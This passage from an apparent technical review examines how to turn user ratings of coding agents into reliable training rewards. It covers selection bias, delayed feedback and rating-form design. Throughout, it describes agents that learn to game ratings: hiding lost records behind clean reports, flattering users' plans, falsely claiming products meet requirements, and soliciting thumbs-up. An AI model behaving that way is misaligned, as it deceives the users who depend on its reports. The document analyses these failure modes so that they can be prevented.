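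Each developer gave one estimate at the end for all the tasks together, so the trial doesn't show how well people can rate individual episodes. If every user overrated every episode by the same amount, the error would do little harm in training, because the baseline would subtract most of it. The harm comes from overestimates that depend on how the agent behaves. For instance, users might feel faster with an agent that constantly shows signs of activity, though the trial doesn't show whether they do.

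Its main result is also out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial finished their tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newly recruited developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers did not take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those asked said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Time had also become harder to measure because developers switched to other work while an agent was running.

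*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with METR's own figures, which went from 19% slower to 18% faster, though both intervals are wide. The first trial is therefore poor evidence that agents slow developers down today, but it is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong about whether something helps or hinders their own work.

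In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI, but the median claimed gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR suspects that these figures are also too high for some respondents. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

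METR attributes the gap between speed and value to AI making some tasks so quick that people do them even though they aren't worth much. Its example is an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a researcher a long time to build but isn't important to the project. A migration agent that adds an attractive dashboard nobody asked for may likewise earn a thumbs-up for it, even if the dashboard has little value.

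Some of the harm also falls on people who never get to rate the work. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing their changes, the bugs per developer and the incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than their output. In the migration, the person who pressed thumbs-up may not be the person who has to explain the low monthly totals.

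### Agents that agree with the user

People give higher ratings to answers that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what pleases them, in advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges thought the protagonist was in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either endorsed or criticized the protagonist's behaviour. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers made the model sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

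In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher on average, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. The published version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Science*, includes a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

Nine percent is a lot for agent ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of the coding agent OpenHands to rate its work and found that changing the underlying model changed their satisfaction by about 6% to 8%. The scales and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but flattery may well raise an agent's ratings as much as an upgrade to a better model.

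Suppose the user's instructions for the migration had included "skip anything that doesn't parse". One agent calls this a sensible plan and follows it. Another warns that it would lose records the company needs and asks to store them separately. The second agent does better work, but it has told the user that the plan was wrong. If users react to agents as Cheng's participants did to advisers, the first agent will get better ratings.

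In a coding task, unlike a quarrel, the user can run the result, which should limit the effect where faults are easy to see. But the sycophantic answers also led participants to consider themselves (or the protagonist) more in the right than critical answers did, by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the live one. If the agent has just assured a user that the plan was sound, the user may therefore check the result less carefully, though nobody measured this.

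### Rating work the user did not see

In all of these cases, users misjudge what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that users judge well and shows that training can still go wrong if they see only part of what happened.

Let $\vec s$ be everything that happened in an episode and $G(\vec s)$ its true value to the user. The user sees only $\vec o(\vec s)$, for example the closing report, and forms a belief $B(\vec s'\mid \vec o)$ about which course of events $\vec s'$ lies behind it. A reasonable user then judges the episode by its expected value under that belief:

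$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B\bigl(\vec s'\mid \vec o(\vec s)\bigr)\,G(\vec s').$$

Training on enough of this feedback maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the work looks, in place of the average of $G$, which is how good it is. Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ for these two averages. Their difference can be split into two parts,

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-},$$

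where $\bar E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the user overestimates episodes and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amount by which the user underestimates them.

Suppose the policy that looks best is not the policy that is best. It has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. Its $\bar E^{+}$ must therefore be higher than the best policy's, its $\bar E^{-}$ must be lower, or both. If $\bar E^{+}$ is higher, the agent looks better partly because users overrate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. If $\bar E^{-}$ is lower, the agent has given up some real value to avoid being underrated, which they call *overjustification*.

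The migration illustrates both, with invented numbers. A pipeline that loses no records is worth 1 to the user, and one that silently loses some is worth 0.2. If the agent finds malformed records and reports them, the result is worth 0.8, because the user has to decide what to do with them. When a report mentions no problems, the user assigns probability $h$ to the agent hiding a loss, so the expected value of the work to the user is $(1-h)\times 1+h\times 0.2=1-0.8h$. If there are no malformed records, the agent can also attach a long log that proves it, but reading the log takes the user's afternoon and reduces the value to 0.9.

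| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, $h=5\%$ | $h=20\%$ | $h=40\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records: skips them, clean report | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Bad records: reports them | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No bad records: clean report | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| No bad records: clean report and long log | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Hiding the loss looks better to the user than reporting it when their level of suspicion, $h$, is below 25%, and attaching the log looks better than leaving it out when $h$ is above 12.5%. A trusting user therefore teaches the agent to hide failures, a suspicious one teaches it to show off its effort, and a user in between teaches it both. In this example, no level of suspicion leads to ratings that reward the right behaviour in both situations.

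Lang and colleagues tested two similar cases in simulation. In one, an agent installing software could suppress error messages, and in the other it could print a long log the user would rather not see. The trained agent switched behaviours at the predicted thresholds in the first case, and did so with four exceptions in the second.

The theorem assumes that users compare pairs of episodes and make an unlimited number of comparisons. The reasoning in the table also holds for thumbs ratings, as long as a higher apparent value makes a thumbs-up more likely. The theory also assumes that what the user sees depends only on what happened, so the agent can hide information but cannot make false claims. This is too optimistic for real agents, which can do both when they write their own closing reports.

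The problem would disappear if users knew exactly how the agent behaves, because the value they expect would then be right on average. But they have little chance of learning this when the agent changes so often. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor can release an improved version of its model every five hours. Knowing what users believe would help a developer, but not when two courses of events leave the user with the same evidence. In that case, the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the difference between them matters.

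There is less evidence from real users. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues found that satisfaction rose by 3.1% when OpenHands made a task list for complex jobs and showed it to the user. Users could have been rewarding visible effort, but they could equally have been rewarding better work, since the version without a plan was 12.8% more likely to misunderstand what the user wanted.

### Are ratings of whole tasks crisper?

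Two groups that build coding agents disagree about what will happen to ratings as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback that is "less frequent but also crisper". Wang, Chen and colleagues, who work with data from OpenHands, call ratings subjective and noisy in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026). They warn that a rating may reflect a surface impression, an accidental click or a bug the user found only later.

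Cursor's view is a forecast, since most of its interactions are short and its model currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But the view has some merit, because people can run a finished pipeline, while nobody can say whether the first forty steps of a migration were good until the pipeline exists. Meta's users also reserved their ratings for concrete answers.

The ratings that Chen, Malhotra and colleagues collected give some support to each side. OpenHands asked users for one to five stars whenever the agent stopped working. Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, giving an average of 4.07 stars. The low ratings, at least, seem to have been justified. The researchers read 20 sessions with low ratings and found real failures, such as failed tests, missing software and servers that did not start. Users had often grown angry only after several attempts to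 get past the same error.

Across all rated sessions, ratings correlated only weakly with whether code was pushed to the shared repository (0.117) or committed, meaning saved as a finished change (0.101). If 80% of sessions contained good work, code was pushed in exactly those sessions, and users gave the wrong thumb 20% of the time, the correlation with pushing would be 0.51. For it to be as low as 0.12, users would have to be wrong about 43% of the time, when random ratings would be wrong 50% of the time. The real error rate is presumably much lower, because people push bad code and sometimes have no need to push good code.

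Other attempts to explain the ratings did not do much better. A statistical model with 15 features of the session, including the user's tone, reached a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. Language models that read the full record reached at most 0.23, and their estimates were generally lower than the users' ratings. The unexplained variation could be noise, personal habit, or aspects of quality that neither method picked up.

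Users' ratings also differed from the results of automatic tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching types of task. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but almost 18 points behind in the ratings. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues see this as a weakness of benchmarks, but it could also be a weakness of ratings. Some comparisons had as few as 35 ratings, so part of the difference may be chance. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the work was, and they acknowledge that they did not model errors in the ratings.

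None of these sessions settles what happens after two days of unsupervised work. Users sent a median of ten messages per session, so they were closely involved. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a bad episode contains one serious fault. With probability $v$ the fault is obvious from the result, for instance because the program crashes. Otherwise the user notices it only by looking at the step where it happened, and has time to look at $k$ of the $T$ steps. The chance of noticing the fault is

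$$c=v+(1-v)\frac{k}{T}.$$

Suppose a user has time to check 20 steps. If the agent asks for a rating after 40 steps, when the pipeline does not yet run, perhaps only 20% of faults are obvious. The user can check half the steps, and so notices 60% of the faults in total. After 400 steps the finished pipeline can be run, so perhaps 50% of faults are obvious, but the user can check only one step in twenty and notices 52.5% in total. About 58% of faults would have to be obvious from the result for the rating of the whole task to be as reliable as the earlier one. Cursor's prediction therefore holds for tasks where completion exposes most of the faults, such as a web page that either works or doesn't, but fails for tasks like the migration, where the result runs without errors but is wrong.

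The same figures suggest that the two kinds of rating deserve different amounts of trust. If 80% of the work is good, and users notice 52.5% of the bad work and wrongly reject 5% of the good, then a thumbs-up raises the probability that the work is good from 80% to 89%. A thumbs-down raises the probability that it is bad from 20% to 72%. Cursor's description fits the thumbs-down fairly well. Wang's warning about bugs discovered late applies mostly to the thumbs-up, which is also the rating an agent learns to seek.

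A developer could test this by asking users to rate each episode on completion and again two weeks later. If users withdraw their thumbs-up more often after long tasks than after short ones, ratings become less reliable as tasks get longer. In the migration, the second rating would come five days after someone traced the missing records.

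## Collecting ratings: whom to ask, when to ask and what to show

A rating depends on who gives it, how long they wait and what they have seen of the work by then. The developer has some control over all three, and it is worth using that control because nobody can tell from a stored thumbs-up whether the user tested, say, the data pipeline an agent built or only read the agent's report on it.

### How many users rate, and who they are

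Most products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, but users rarely press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used the coding assistant in Google's internal editor. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of their conversations. Nam and colleagues think users have too little reason to interrupt their work to rate a reply.

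The rate for ChatGPT seems to be lower still. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one in every 10,000 conversations from June 2024 to June 2025 and found about 60,000 replies that a user had rated and then followed with another message, which implies about 600 million such ratings across the whole product. Users sent about 450 million messages a day at the start of the period and 2.6 billion at the end, so they rated roughly one reply in 800. The true rate must be higher, because this count omits ratings of a conversation's last reply, where Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up cluster on Meta's products.

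More users give ratings when asked. OpenHands, which requested a star rating whenever its agent stopped, received one for about 5% of sessions. In a trial of an agent for clinical genome analysis, the researchers asked participants to rate every completed analysis and received 96 ratings for 111 conversations, or 86.5%. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) calls this figure conservative, since one analysis could take several conversations. Paying customers will respond less often than study participants, but a response rate of 2% is evidently a result of how the developer asks.

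Most ratings are positive. In the ChatGPT sample, 86% were thumbs-up. Users' written messages, however, express negative sentiment more often than positive. At Google, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Dissatisfied users have to write another message to get the work fixed, whereas satisfied users can leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and gives the same explanation.

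These messages can't easily replace ratings, because people hardly agree on what the messages express. Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI had three annotators judge whether a user's next message showed satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.14 against their most common label. The annotators saw only the users' messages, without ChatGPT's replies, which may explain part of the disagreement. GPT-5's labels also matched users' ratings only after a thumbs-up, when it classified the next message as satisfied 9.5 times as often as dissatisfied. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally common.

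Less is known about who the raters are. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of them under 35 and nearly two thirds of them men. Daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of 78 respondents who had never given feedback, about a third did not know they could. More than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT, which is far more often than any product's logs suggest. The survey recruited partly among people who give feedback, and some may also have overstated how often they do.

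### What the missing ratings hide

Raters can differ from other users in exactly the respect that the rating is supposed to measure. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the agent's work and 1% of these rate it, while 5% of the dissatisfied users do. Out of 10,000 episodes, the developer receives 80 thumbs-up from the 8,000 satisfied users and 100 thumbs-down from the 2,000 dissatisfied ones. Only 44% of the ratings are positive. In general, if $p$ is the share of satisfied users, $q$ the share of thumbs-up among the ratings, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

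$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

The 86% share of thumbs-up among ChatGPT ratings is therefore a poor measure of how many of its users are satisfied. The true share would be 97% if dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and 75% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. Collecting more ratings in the same way does not narrow this range.

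A constant ratio $r_1/r_0$ would do limited harm in training, because it would multiply the odds of a thumbs-up by the same factor for every behaviour, and better behaviour would still earn a larger share of thumbs-up. But an agent can change the ratio. If it ends each report by asking users to leave a thumbs-up if the work helped them, 2% of satisfied users might respond where 1% did before. In the example above, the share of thumbs-up would then rise from 44% to 62% although the work is no better, and training would reinforce the request.

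### Weighting the ratings and asking at random

Statisticians correct for uneven response with *inverse-propensity weighting*. The propensity $e(x)$ is the probability that a user with characteristics $x$ rates an episode. Each rating $y_i$ counts $1/e(x_i)$ times, so that it also stands in for similar episodes that nobody rated:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}}\frac{y_i}{e(x_i)}.$$

Suppose daily users and occasional users each run 5,000 migrations. Daily users rate 4% of their migrations and are satisfied with 90%, while occasional users rate 1% and are satisfied with 60%. The developer receives 180 thumbs-up out of 200 ratings from daily users and 30 out of 50 from occasional users. That is 84% overall, but the true satisfaction rate is 75%. Weighting each rating from a daily user by 25 and each from an occasional user by 100 gives $(180\times25+30\times100)/10{,}000$, which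 is 75%. The developer can estimate each group's probability of rating from the logs, which record who rated and who did not. The weighted estimate is noisier because a few heavily weighted ratings have a large influence on it. The 250 ratings are worth about as much as 160 equally weighted ones.

The method assumes that among users with the same characteristics, satisfied and dissatisfied ones are equally likely to rate. This assumption fails in the example with 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. If the developer knows nothing else about the users, every rating gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 44%. The correct weights would be 100 for a thumbs-up and 20 for a thumbs-down, but to find them the developer would need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what the method is meant to estimate. The ratings alone can't show this, because a product that satisfies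 80% of its users, with response rates of 1% among satisfied users and 5% among dissatisfied ones, produces the same data as a product that satisfies 44%, with a response rate of 1.8% in both groups.

The developer can tell these two products apart by picking some episodes at random and trying hard to get an answer for each, with a direct question, a reminder or a small payment. If 400 users answer and 80% of them are satisfied, the standard error is two percentage points. The odds of a thumbs-up are then 4 in the random sample, compared with 0.8 among the volunteers, so dissatisfied users must be five times as likely as satisfied ones to volunteer a rating. While that ratio holds, the developer can give each volunteered thumbs-down a fifth of the weight of a thumbs-up. A new version of the agent may change the ratio, so the developer has to keep sampling at random.

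Some people will ignore even a direct question. If 50% of the satisfied users and 70% of the dissatisfied ones answer it, the share of thumbs-up is 74%, which is much closer to the truth than 44%. A high response rate also limits how wrong the result can be. When 86.5% of the sample answers, as in the genome trial, the true share must lie within a range of 13.5 points. When only 1.8% answers, it can lie anywhere between 1% and 99%.

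The developer can ask for ratings more often after some episodes than others. They could ask after, say, 20% of the episodes whose outcome is in doubt, where a rating is more informative, and 2% of the others, then weight the ratings by 5 and 50 respectively. These weights correct exactly for the uneven sampling because the developer set the probabilities.

Asking for a rating can change it, because a user who wants to close a pop-up window may press whichever thumb is nearer. Volunteered ratings are still useful for finding failures. In the example, more than half of them are reports of failure, compared with a fifth of the answers in the random sample. The developer should keep the two kinds of rating separate in the data so that each can be used for the purpose it suits.

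### Silence and late ratings

A developer short of ratings cannot safely count silence as approval, because dissatisfied users often leave without a word too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, notes that people who act on an assistant's advice and regret it may never return to say so. At Google, developers who had written more negative messages were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following four weeks (the correlation was 0.15). In the ChatGPT sample, thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down by six to one overall, but the two were about equally common when the user's next message showed no clear sentiment, so treating those neutral messages as approval would have been wrong about half the time.

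After a long task, silence may also mean that the user has not found the fault yet. Advertisers have a similar problem when they predict which clicks on an advertisement will lead to a purchase, because the purchase can come up to a month after the click. If they train a model on yesterday's clicks and count everyone who has not yet bought something as a failure, the model will underestimate how likely a click is to lead to a purchase.

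The usual remedy goes back to Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). It estimates two things together, whether the event will ever happen and how long it will take. Applied to ratings, let $p$ be the probability that an episode will eventually receive a thumbs-down, and let the delay follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$. The probability that the thumbs-down has arrived by time $a$ is then

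$$p\,(1-e^{-\lambda a}).$$

If 10% of tasks will end in a thumbs-down after a mean delay of five days, only 3.3% show one after two days.

| Days since the agent finished | Episodes showing a thumbs-down | Chance that a silent episode will still get one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| 14 | 9.4% | 0.7% |

To fit the model, the developer chooses $p$ and $\lambda$, which may both depend on the type of task, so as to maximize the likelihood of the data. As Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write it out, an event that arrived after a delay $d$ adds $\log p+\log\lambda-\lambda d$ to the log-likelihood, and a case that has been silent for a time $a$ adds

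$$\log\bigl(1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda a}\bigr).$$

When the agent has just finished, $a$ is 0 and this term is $\log 1$, or zero, so a silent episode doesn't affect the estimate. As time passes, the term approaches $\log(1-p)$, the value it would have if the developer knew that no thumbs-down would ever come.

This likelihood can have several peaks, which makes it slow to maximize. Safari and colleagues propose fitting the naive model, in which silence counts as a final answer, and correcting its result afterwards. In the simplest case, if 3.3% of two-day-old episodes have a thumbs-down and 33% of all delays are shorter than two days, the eventual rate is 3.3% / 33%, or 10%. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, reweight the training examples to make up for labels that have not arrived, and report better results than the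 existing method on both stored data and a live system. Such corrections also avoid some of the expense of a second model for delays. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) warns that estimating delays separately would make a production system considerably more costly and complex.

The exponential distribution may not suit the migration. It makes a thumbs-down most likely right after the work ends and steadily less likely after that. But someone finds the missing records when the monthly totals come out, so complaints about migrations may cluster at the end of the month. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) learns the shape of the delays from the data instead of assuming it, and this method predicted purchases better on a real data set.

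A more important difference between ratings and purchases is that the advertiser eventually learns of every purchase, while most dissatisfied users never leave a rating. The $p$ in the model is therefore the probability that a thumbs-down arrives, not the probability that the work was bad. A delay model corrects only for late ratings, so the developer still needs the random sample to correct for missing ones.

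The correction matters most when comparing versions of the agent. Suppose users give 1,000 episodes 20 thumbs-up within the first hour and 10 thumbs-down with a mean delay of five days. The ratings are 92% positive after one day and 68% positive after two weeks. A developer who compares yesterday's release with one from two weeks ago will see a false improvement of 24 points. With releases as frequent as Cursor's, a developer could repeat this mistake several times a day. The simplest way to avoid it is to compare ratings that arrived within the same length of time after the work.

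### Asking at once, after a wait or at milestones

If the developer asks for a rating as soon as the agent stops, the task is still fresh in users' minds and the model that did the work is probably still in use. Two weeks later, users know much more about the result, but fewer of them will answer.

In an invented example, 80% of the work is good, and users wrongly reject 5% of the good work whether they are asked early or late. They notice 40% of the bad work if asked immediately and 90% if asked after two weeks. By the entropy formula, an early rating gives 0.11 bits of information about the quality of the work and a late one gives 0.44. Waiting therefore yields more information in total as long as the late response rate is more than about a quarter of the early one. This comparison slightly favours early ratings because it leaves out the harm of rewarding an agent for hiding faults.

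How long to wait before asking for a rating depends on the task. A user may see all the faults of a web page within an hour but need until the end of the month to see those of a migration to a new pipeline. It seems better to ask after an event that tests the work, such as the new pipeline's first monthly report, than after a fixed wait. The developer can have the software that runs the agent detect this event, or ask the user in advance when they expect to know whether the job succeeded.

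Users could also rate the work at milestones, such as the plan, the first migrated table and the finished pipeline. They would have less to remember each time, and each rating would cover fewer steps. But fewer faults are visible in half-finished work, and each request interrupts a user who delegated the job to do something else. Users may also give few ratings at milestones where the agent asks for guidance, as happened with clarifying questions on Meta's products.

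Whenever the developer asks for a rating, the user should be able to change it later. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT did not allow this at the time of their survey. Without this option, the thumbs-up in the migration would have stood even after the company discovered its missing records. A change from thumbs-up to thumbs-down is also more informative than either rating alone, because it identifies an episode that looked better than it was.

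### Rating after seeing the consequences

Real consequences can take months to appear, and someone has to live with them. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates the consequences and shows them to the rater before asking for a judgement.

Liang and colleagues' main test case is a shopping assistant. The assistant can see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer sees little of this and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. During training, a language model (Llama-3.1-70B) plays the customer, questions the assistant and decides whether to buy. It then picks the better of two interactions. In the ordinary set-up it judges right after the decision, while in the hindsight set-up it first learns how the purchase turned out, for example whether the television really has 8K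 resolution. The researchers trained two smaller models on 10,000 of these comparisons and scored each by its *true utility* to the customer: −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would have met the requirement.

When the assistant was trained on immediate judgements, simulated customers grew more satisfied over the course of training, but their true utility fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that products met a customer's requirement when none did. When it was trained on judgements made with hindsight, satisfaction and utility rose together.

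Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained assistants and rate them both before and after learning whether the product met the requirement.

| | Assistant trained on immediate judgements | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
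| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants are practically tied in the first row. If the developer had asked for ratings when the conversation ended, as most products do, the ratings would have shown no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

A customer's immediate judgement depends on expectations that the assistant can raise by exaggerating. The method avoids this problem because the simulator does not read the conversation, so nothing the assistant says can influence its forecast. Liang and colleagues conclude that the simulator can be somewhat wrong without giving the assistant a reason to deceive. Its errors can still teach the assistant other bad habits. If it always predicted that cheap televisions last ten years, the assistant would learn to recommend them.

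In the shop, a table of product features shows whether the purchase was good, but the migration has nothing comparable. A simulator that relied on the agent's report would predict correct monthly totals, and the agent could again improve its rating by writing a better report. A simulator that read all 400 steps might notice the skipped records, but it would then be doing the inspection that the user could not. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need a simulation that adapts to the context. A language model gave all the ratings in training, so the study does not show how well the method works with human judgements.

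For some agent tasks, the developer can replace the simulation with a trial run. The software could run last month's data through both the old and the new pipeline and show the user the two totals before asking for a rating. This requires some computing but no forecast. In the example, it would have revealed the loss nine days earlier if last month's data also contained malformed records.

### What the form should ask and show

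A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating lets users decide what they are rating. One agent might succeed at 90% of its tasks and seem pleasant to 60% of users, while another succeeds at 80% and seems pleasant to 90%. If users press thumbs-up only when the agent is both successful and pleasant, and the two are independent, the first agent gets a thumbs-up 54% of the time and the second 72%. Training on those ratings makes the agent more pleasant but worse at its tasks.

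The form should ask separately whether the result works, whether the agent reported truthfully what it did, and whether it was pleasant to work with. The developer could then leave the answers about pleasantness out of the reward. Asking about it would still help, because users who can record separately that the agent was friendly may be less inclined to let that affect their answer about the work. The separation will not be perfect, since people who like an agent probably also judge its work more kindly. The form also needs a "don't know" option. The user in the migration could not tell whether the report was truthful, and a forced answer would have been a guess based on its tone.

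Longer forms get fewer answers. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs but only 29% had ever written a comment, and those who did write comments did so less regularly. A developer can keep the form short by showing each user one of the three questions, chosen at random. Each user then presses only one button, and the developer still collects ratings of all three qualities across many users. *Feedback by Design* (2026) studies how a chat interface can help people give more structured feedback, in the hope of eventually providing better training signals.

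Better questions help little if the user lacks the evidence to answer them. In the shopping study, the same people rated the same conversation with and without knowing whether the product met the requirement. Knowing this lowered their ratings of the deceptive assistant by 1.09 points and left their ratings of the other assistant unchanged. A rating form for agent tasks should probably show the same kind of information, which is short, directly relevant to the goal and not supplied by the assistant.

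One option is to show users a log of risky actions, such as deleting data, skipping records, switching off a test or contacting an outside server. The software around the agent should write this log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out. For the migration, two lines giving the number of records read and the number written would have been enough. The log has to stay short, or the agent will learn to impress users with its length. It should also appear after every episode, so that users do not take its presence for a warning. Its main weakness is that the agent may learn to do the same damage in ways the log does not cover. For example, if the log lists deletions, the agent can filter records out while reading them instead of deleting them.

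Another option is to show the user a critique from a second model, which reads the whole episode and points out suspicious steps. In the earlier example, where half of all faults were obvious from the result, a user who checked 20 steps at random noticed 52.5% of faults. If a critic chose the 20 steps and included the faulty one 60% of the time, the user would notice 80%. But critics also raise false alarms, which might lead users to reject 15% of the good work, up from 5%. If 80% of the work is good, a thumbs-up would then be right 94% of the time, up from 89%, but a thumbs-down would be right only 57% of the time, down from 72%. Overall, each rating would carry about a third more information than before, so on these figures the critic is worth using.

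The less obvious risk is that users repeat the critic's judgment instead of forming their own. The ratings would then add nothing to the critic's own output, and the agent would learn to satisfy the critic. The developer can measure how much the critique changes ratings by asking for them before and after users see it, as the shopping study did with its additional fact. To find out whether the critique makes ratings more accurate, the developer can plant known faults in practice episodes and show the critique to a random half of the raters.

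### What to record with each rating

Every correction in this section needs information that the developer must store when the work happens, because it is hard or impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

| Record | In the migration | What the developer needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the software around it | The release that did the work, not the one in use nine days later | Attributing a late thumbs-down to the right model |
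| Full trace | All 400 steps, with the probability the model gave to each action | Finding step 120, and computing the update |
| Times | When the agent finished, when the user opened the result, and when they gave or changed a rating | Estimating delays, and comparing versions at the same age |
| Solicited or volunteered | Solicited, with the probability of being asked | Weighting the rating |
| Question and evidence shown | One thumb, the closing report and no record counts | Judging how much the user could have known |

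Unrated episodes need the same record, since the developer cannot estimate a propensity from the rated ones alone. The developer must therefore store a lot of other people's data. The trace of a migration may contain customer names, prices or medical details, and some companies will not allow a developer to keep it or train on it. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, for instance, excluded users who had opted out of training from its main sample of messages. Such refusals also filter the data, before users decide whether to rate. A hospital is more likely to refuse than a shop that is moving its product list, so the developer will probably have the fewest ratings for work where losing a record does the most harm.

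## Turning thumbs into a reward despite wrong labels

A developer can use a stored rating as the reward in the policy gradient, use it to train a reward model that then supplies the reward, or train the policy directly on the approved and rejected episodes. Wrong ratings affect all three methods. The developer can correct for them if users err at constant rates, but correcting for them is much harder if the errors change with the agent's behaviour.

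### Using the rating as the reward

The simplest reward is $R=y$, where $y$ is the rating. The advantage is then $y-m$, where $m$ is the baseline ($b$ is an error rate in this section). The update uses the rating directly, without a second model, so the agent can exploit only the users' mistakes.

This method wastes data because the agent learns nothing from unrated episodes and late ratings lose value as the model changes. It therefore works better for products with many short tasks and quick feedback than for two-day migrations.

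### Training a model to predict ratings

A reward model reads the request $x$ and the episode $\tau$ and computes a score $u(x,\tau)$. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns this score into a predicted probability of a thumbs-up. Training minimizes the *binary cross-entropy*, averaged over the rated episodes:

$$-\bigl[\,y\log\sigma(u)+(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(u))\,\bigr].$$

If the model predicts a thumbs-up with 90% confidence, the loss is 0.1 if the user gives a thumbs-up and 2.3 if the user gives a thumbs-down. Over many ratings, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The trained model can score the 98% of episodes that nobody rated, as well as multiple attempts at the same practice task, which no customer would rate.

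Nie and colleagues trained such models at Meta on five kinds of user reaction, mostly starting from a small version of the language model Llama 3.1. They used only two of the models, one predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and only to select replies as training examples. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons, because user reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They consider it an open question how best to use such reactions in reinforcement learning.

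A reward model trained on users' ratings can repeat their mistakes even when its input includes parts of the episode they didn't read. For example, the agent may write a line of code at step 120 that skips malformed records. If users who never noticed such lines gave a thumbs-up, the most accurate prediction is a thumbs-up, so the model learns the users' oversights along with their preferences.

A reward model is the better choice when ratings are rare but unrated episodes or practice tasks are plentiful. The developer still needs enough ratings to train it and has to watch for episodes it scores too highly.

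### Training directly on approved and rejected episodes

Many training methods need pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, but a user who rates a single migration doesn't provide a pair. *KTO* (Ethayarajh et al., 2024) introduces Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which needs only individual examples labelled desirable or undesirable. The name refers to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

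KTO compares the policy with a frozen copy of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from before training. Its implicit reward for an episode is the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it:

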